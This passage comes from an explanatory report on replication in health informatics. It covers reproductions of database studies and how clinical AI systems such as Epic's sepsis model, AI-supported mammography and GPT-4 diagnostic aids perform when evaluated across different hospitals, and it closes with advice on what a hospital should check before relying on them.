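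The difference is 1.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of 7 or 8. Reporting may have improved modestly, but most studies clearly still left the figure out. The comparison covers only one item, and some of the later studies must have been under way before the guideline came out, so it doesn't show whether reporting guidelines work in general.

### What happens when someone tries to reproduce the analysis

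Researchers who study the effects of drugs and other medical products in health databases have gone further. In *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data*, Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce 150 published studies using the same databases. They rebuilt each analysis from its published description instead of rerunning the original code. They did this without looking at the original results, and made informed guesses where the description was incomplete.

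The original and reproduced effects had a correlation of 0.85. They were also typically similar in size, which a high correlation doesn't guarantee, because two sets of numbers can rise and fall together even if one is always twice as large. The median ratio of original to reproduced effect was 1.0, and half the ratios lay between 0.9 and 1.1. The full range was 0.3 to 2.1, so a few results changed a great deal.

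Much of the trouble came from missing details. Wang and colleagues assessed the reporting of 250 studies and found only three that someone could reproduce without guessing in any major category. One breast cancer study had used a "modified" score for patients' other illnesses without explaining the modification. It reported that 97% of patients scored zero, but the reproduction found 12%. When the team later guessed that the original researchers had left cancer out of the score, the figure rose to 74%, still well below 97%.

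Better descriptions would not have solved every problem. The reproduction of a study of sedatives and death found a markedly higher death rate because the company that supplied the data had revised its historical records after the original study, adding older and sicker patients and more information about deaths.

These results are encouraging for database research, but a similar reanalysis of the Pittsburgh records would not have helped settle the argument about the rollout.

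Moving an analysis to new data is harder, even for the people who wrote it. *The challenges of replication* (2025) describes a team that studied which people with diabetes were most likely to need hospital care after catching COVID-19. The team first used data from Greater Manchester, which has 2.9 million residents, then repeated the study with records covering England's 57 million. The second study had the same analysts, data engineers and code.

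The statistical scripts ran unchanged once the data were in the right format, but getting them there was the difficult part. The national records from family doctors lacked three of the original study's variables, including vitamin D levels. They also lacked some codes for severe mental illness, so the team had to abandon its first plan, which was to repeat a study on COVID-19 and mental health. The team proposed the term "data reproducibility" for the ability to prepare equivalent data from a different database. Its experience supports the 2018 paper's call for shared infrastructure and suggests that publishing code is not enough.

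Openness has improved somewhat. The research consortium that gave the team access to the national records requires its members to publish their protocols, analysis code and lists of diagnostic codes.

### The proposals that made little headway

Journals have encouraged replication more than they have made room for it. The Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association (JAMIA) published both the 2018 paper and the count, and its editor strongly endorsed replication in the title of a 2021 editorial, *Replication studies and diversity, equity, and inclusion strategies are critical* (Bakken, 2021). But no companion journal for replications seems to have followed. JAMIA's sister journal, JAMIA Open, invites "novel research and insights". AMIA, the association behind both journals, says that JAMIA Open authors "are encouraged" to share data and source code, which is not a requirement.

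JAMIA's peer review guidance, *For reviewers*, calls for accuracy, completeness, a suitable tone and adherence to the journal's guidelines, but its list of what makes a good review does not mention whether another team could repeat the study. In bioinformatics, a neighboring field that analyzes biological data, *The five pillars of computational reproducibility* reports that few journals check during peer review whether an analysis can be rerun.

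Most standards for replications come from outside health informatics. Social scientists have the *Handbook for Reproduction and Replication Studies v1.0*, and Chinman and colleagues presented an Implementation Replication Framework in *Proceedings of the 15th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*. Health informatics has IMPISCO and a format that Coiera and Tong proposed for labeling replication studies clearly. There is no sign that other research groups have adopted IMPISCO.

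Researchers also have not settled which results to repeat. Davis-Stober et al. (2025), in *How can we make sound replication decisions*, offer a general framework in which the decision depends partly on what scientists value. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, published in January 2026, still lists as a research priority determining when a replication is informative and when it is redundant.

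Researchers also still lack an agreed set of context variables. *Clinical decision support systems for maternity care* pooled results from a varied group of systems and found that they improved the odds of a desired outcome by 69% (24% to 130%). One simple system raised vaccination among eligible mothers who had recently given birth from 0% to 59%. The review attributes this largely to how well the system fitted its setting, and says that researchers still struggle to identify the "active ingredients" that would let another hospital get the same improvement, which is the problem the context variables were meant to solve.

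Training and leadership are harder to track. In 2022 Coiera said that the field had no replication culture, which suggests that he, at least, had seen little change. Psychology is still well ahead. *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines* identified 177 replication studies from 2018 and 2019, of which 86 were in psychology and 42 in the whole of health science.

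The most important remaining task is to repeat a sample of major results in health informatics. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have attempted this or updated the 2021 count. Cost is an obvious obstacle, since psychologists can often rerun an experiment with a room and some volunteers, while a hospital has to install software and retrain its staff. A smaller project could start with laboratory usability studies and reanalyses of existing records. It would miss many of the effects that matter most to patients, but would give the field its first estimate of how often its published results can be replicated.

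## Clinical AI: what a published evaluation shows about the next hospital (2022 to 2026)

The 2018 paper does not discuss AI, but Enrico Coiera and Sidong Liu extended its argument to clinical AI in 2022, in *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. They wrote that researchers make little or no effort to repeat trials of clinical AI and seldom report harm to patients. For example, only one of 17 trials of health chatbots had reported patient safety outcomes. They also warned that a system that works well in one hospital may do worse in another.

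Transportability is how well an AI system keeps its performance when moved to another setting. Researchers usually check it by external validation, testing a predictive model on patients from a place or period that its developers did not use to build it. Coiera and Liu cite a well-known model for predicting death from COVID-19. Three replication studies could not robustly reproduce its performance. They also describe a system for diagnosing thyroid cancer from ultrasound images. Its sensitivity, the share of cancers it caught, fell from 92% to 84% in different hospitals. This doubles the number of missed cancers, from 80 to 160 for every 1,000 patients with the disease.

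As in the CPOE dispute, the drop alone does not show whether it came from a change in context, such as different patients or scanners, or from a first estimate that was too high.

Coiera and Liu proposed certifying AI the way regulators approve drugs. Using a system in settings and patients where good evidence supports it would be "on-label", and any other use would be "off-label". Hospitals would avoid off-label use or manage it carefully. The idea depends on knowing which features of a hospital belong on the label, and Coiera and Liu acknowledged a large gap in that knowledge.

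### How context alone can change a result

Suppose a system catches 80% of patients who have a condition and correctly clears 90% of those who don't. In a hospital where 10% of patients have the condition, 1,000 patients produce 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 47% of alerts are correct. In a second hospital where only 2% have it, 1,000 patients produce 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so 14% are correct. Nurses in the second hospital would soon learn to ignore the alerts, even though the software is equally accurate in both hospitals and neither evaluation is flawed.

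Many researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The AUROC does not depend directly on how common the condition is, so a difference in how common it is would not by itself explain a large drop.

### Epic's sepsis model

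Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled three outside studies covering 11 sites and 922,754 patients. They found an AUROC of 0.65 (0.61 to 0.70), and no site reached 0.76.

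In the 2018 paper's scheme, these studies are closest to partial replications because they used the same software in other hospitals. They were far easier than repeating the Pittsburgh launch, since a hospital can calculate risk scores in the background without changing anyone's care. Some researchers now describe such work as replication. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) calls its test of Duke University's sepsis model at another health system a "reproducibility study".

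Differences in hospitals' patient populations explain some of the variation in the Epic results. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Of those hospitals, Patel and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56 for the two where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 for the two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%. One reason may be that very sick patients can resemble sepsis patients even when they don't have sepsis.

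The nine results have a standard deviation of about 0.07, and chance accounts for almost none of this variation because each hospital contributed more than 30,000 patient records. A similar tenth hospital could therefore expect an AUROC from about 0.5 to 0.8. Nobody had an estimate of this kind for the effect of CPOE on deaths.

That range overlaps with Epic's, so context could explain a high result at one of Epic's sites. It explains high results at all three less convincingly, and there are also signs of a flaw. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one researcher who tested the model said that Epic had not made an error in its analysis, but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so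 the model could be credited with a diagnosis that a doctor had already made.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The second version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits. The table below shows results at the alert threshold they set for each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

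| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Alert threshold (0 to 100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

Copying another hospital's threshold is risky. At Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. If those patients count as missed, the model caught only 42% of Michigan's cases.

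The study is a partial quasi-replication because Epic deliberately changed the model. Its better results do not support the claims made for the first version, which more than 100 health care organizations were still using in August 2025. Because all four health systems had trained the model on their own patients' data, the study tested a method of building a model more than a single fixed product.

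Even in one set of patients, a model's measured performance depends on how researchers define sepsis and which scores they count. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. They compared the same scores with three established definitions of sepsis and got AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered a lactate test, a common response to suspected sepsis. If two hospitals measured performance differently, a gap of this size between them could easily be mistaken for an effect of context.

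### Mammography after the Swedish trial

Breast screening has stronger evidence. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. The software, Transpara, sent low-risk and intermediate-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

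Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next screening round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly did. It did not establish that AI lowers the rate, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported a 12% reduction as a finding.

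Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, with no increase in false alarms. Most of that gain came from finding about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, since interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared after the two years, and some might never have caused harm. According to the position paper, a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would help settle this.

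When MASAI finished, it was the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that others were under way in Norway, Australia and the UK. The position paper also cites two non-randomized studies that found 17% and 18% more cancers with AI. One of them, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, took place in Germany's national program and used another company's software.

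These studies are best seen as conceptual replications. Like MASAI, they found that AI can help radiologists find more cancers, so there are no conflicting results to explain by a difference in context or a flaw in a study. They are weaker evidence about MASAI's exact procedure. The saving in work also depends on the setting. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no routine second reading for AI to replace.

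A hospital that wants to copy MASAI may also be unable to get the same software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared Transpara 1.7, the version used in the trial, with version 2.1 on 117,709 old Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's final results came out.

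Version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the figure barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%, although 23 of the 200 cancers rose to the highest score and 24 fell below it. The newer version also gave its highest score to 31% of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 25%. It looks better overall, but Larsen and colleagues compared only the software's scores, so how radiologists would respond to the new scores needs a separate test.

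### Language models that help doctors

A faithful repeat is harder to define when doctors use a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, distinguishes flagging findings in images from open-ended reasoning, in which a doctor turns unstructured information into possible diagnoses and a plan. The outcome of such reasoning depends on the model, what the doctor asks and what the doctor does with the answer.

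Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Both groups could use ordinary reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference of 2 points (−4 to 8) is compatible with no benefit. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it apparently missed much of the help it could have given.

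Many of the same researchers then ran a randomized trial with 92 doctors, reported in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). This time the doctors worked through cases about how to manage a patient, and those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2). The trial resembles a partial quasi-replication because the researchers deliberately changed the task. It does not overturn the first result. The change of task may explain why the two trials' results differ, but so may chance, since a benefit of 6.5 points lies within the first trial's interval.

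Both trials used written cases, so neither measured what happened to patients. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 with newer models, so repeating either trial with one of them would test a different intervention.

### Private data, missing code and changing products

In *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2026) surveyed 528 papers from three conferences on AI in health care and 2,082 from the medical database PubMed, all published from 2018 to 2024. They found that 74% used private data or did not share code, which prevents outsiders from attempting a computational reproduction. About 60% to 70% of the conference papers used public data, compared with 25% of the PubMed papers. Fewer than 20% of the PubMed papers linked to code.

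Wu and colleagues got these figures from automated keyword searches and checked them by hand on 30 papers. The searches identified public data use in 33% of those papers, when the true figure was 50%. But only seven of the 30 shared code, so correcting the data figure would probably not change the overall conclusion much. The code figures may even be too high, because a link can lead to code that is incomplete or doesn't run.

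Privacy law is a good reason not to publish patient records, but withholding them makes some serious errors hard to find. One is data leakage, in which a model is trained on information that should be reserved for testing it, making it look better than it is. Wu and colleagues cite leakage in models for premature birth and COVID-19. An outside test on new patients can show that such a model performs poorly, but finding the reason usually requires the original data and code.

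Sometimes a hospital stops using a system before anyone can repeat the study. Coiera and Liu describe an American hospital where COVID-19 changed the usual relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while true cases fell, and the hospital shut the system down. The earlier evaluation could have been sound and still have been a poor guide to how the system would perform the following year.

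Coiera and Liu expected new reporting guidelines to help. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocols of AI trials and CONSORT-AI covers their results. A newer guideline, TRIPOD+AI (2024), covers studies of prediction models. Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues both followed it, and their papers report the definitions and exclusions readers need to compare the results. Wu and colleagues point out, however, that checklists do not test whether a method works and that researchers can fill them in wrongly. Guidelines also don't make a company disclose how it built a commercial product. Epic gives full details of how it developed its sepsis model only to customers.

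### Is local testing enough?

If results vary this much, a hospital might reasonably ignore replication and test the software on its own patients. Wong and colleagues recommend local testing, as do Patel and colleagues. Wu and colleagues cite the argument that a model can be valuable even if it works only for particular groups of patients. Testing a sepsis alert on a hospital's own wards is a more direct way to find out whether it works there than any number of studies elsewhere.

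Small hospitals, however, may have too few cases to measure a model's performance well. Dutta and colleagues' study included two small rural hospitals, which together had 11,215 visits in less than six months. Between 19 and 102 of those visits involved sepsis, depending on the definition. If a model caught 60% of 102 cases, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. With 19 cases it would be about 22 points, too wide to distinguish a good model from a poor one.

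Local tests are even less able to show whether patients benefit. There were only about 175 interval cancers among the nearly 106,000 women in MASAI, too few to show whether AI reduced their number. No single hospital could answer that question alone. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to test whether sepsis alerts save lives, so a hospital that confirmed their accuracy figures would still not know whether the alerts do.

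Monitoring after launch can detect a sudden change like the one during COVID-19, but it can also mislead. Many sepsis definitions count a patient as a case partly because a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, the patient can be recorded as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new model's launch, so this is less of a concern in their study, but the risk is likely greater at a hospital using alerts for the first time.

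Local testing is therefore necessary, but it cannot replace replication. It would be more useful if hospitals shared a protocol and published their results, including the bad ones. The nine-hospital comparison of Epic's first model revealed a pattern that no single hospital could have seen, and an "on-label" certificate would need evidence of such patterns.

### What a hospital should check

Before relying on a published evaluation, a hospital should find out whether it can buy the version the researchers tested, and whether the supplier will retrain or update it. If the version has changed, the published figures describe an earlier product. The hospital should also compare its patients with those in the study, including how common the condition is and how sick they are.

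Staff should also check how the researchers defined the disease, which patients they left out and whether the alerts came before doctors had acted. An accuracy study may justify a trial run, but a claim that the software improves patients' health needs a study that measured their health, preferably a randomized trial repeated elsewhere.

If the evidence still looks good, the hospital can run the software without showing staff its alerts, choose an alert threshold from its own results and count how many false alerts staff would face each day. A hospital with too few cases should pool its results with similar hospitals. Before launch, the hospital should also decide how large a drop in performance would lead it to turn the software off.
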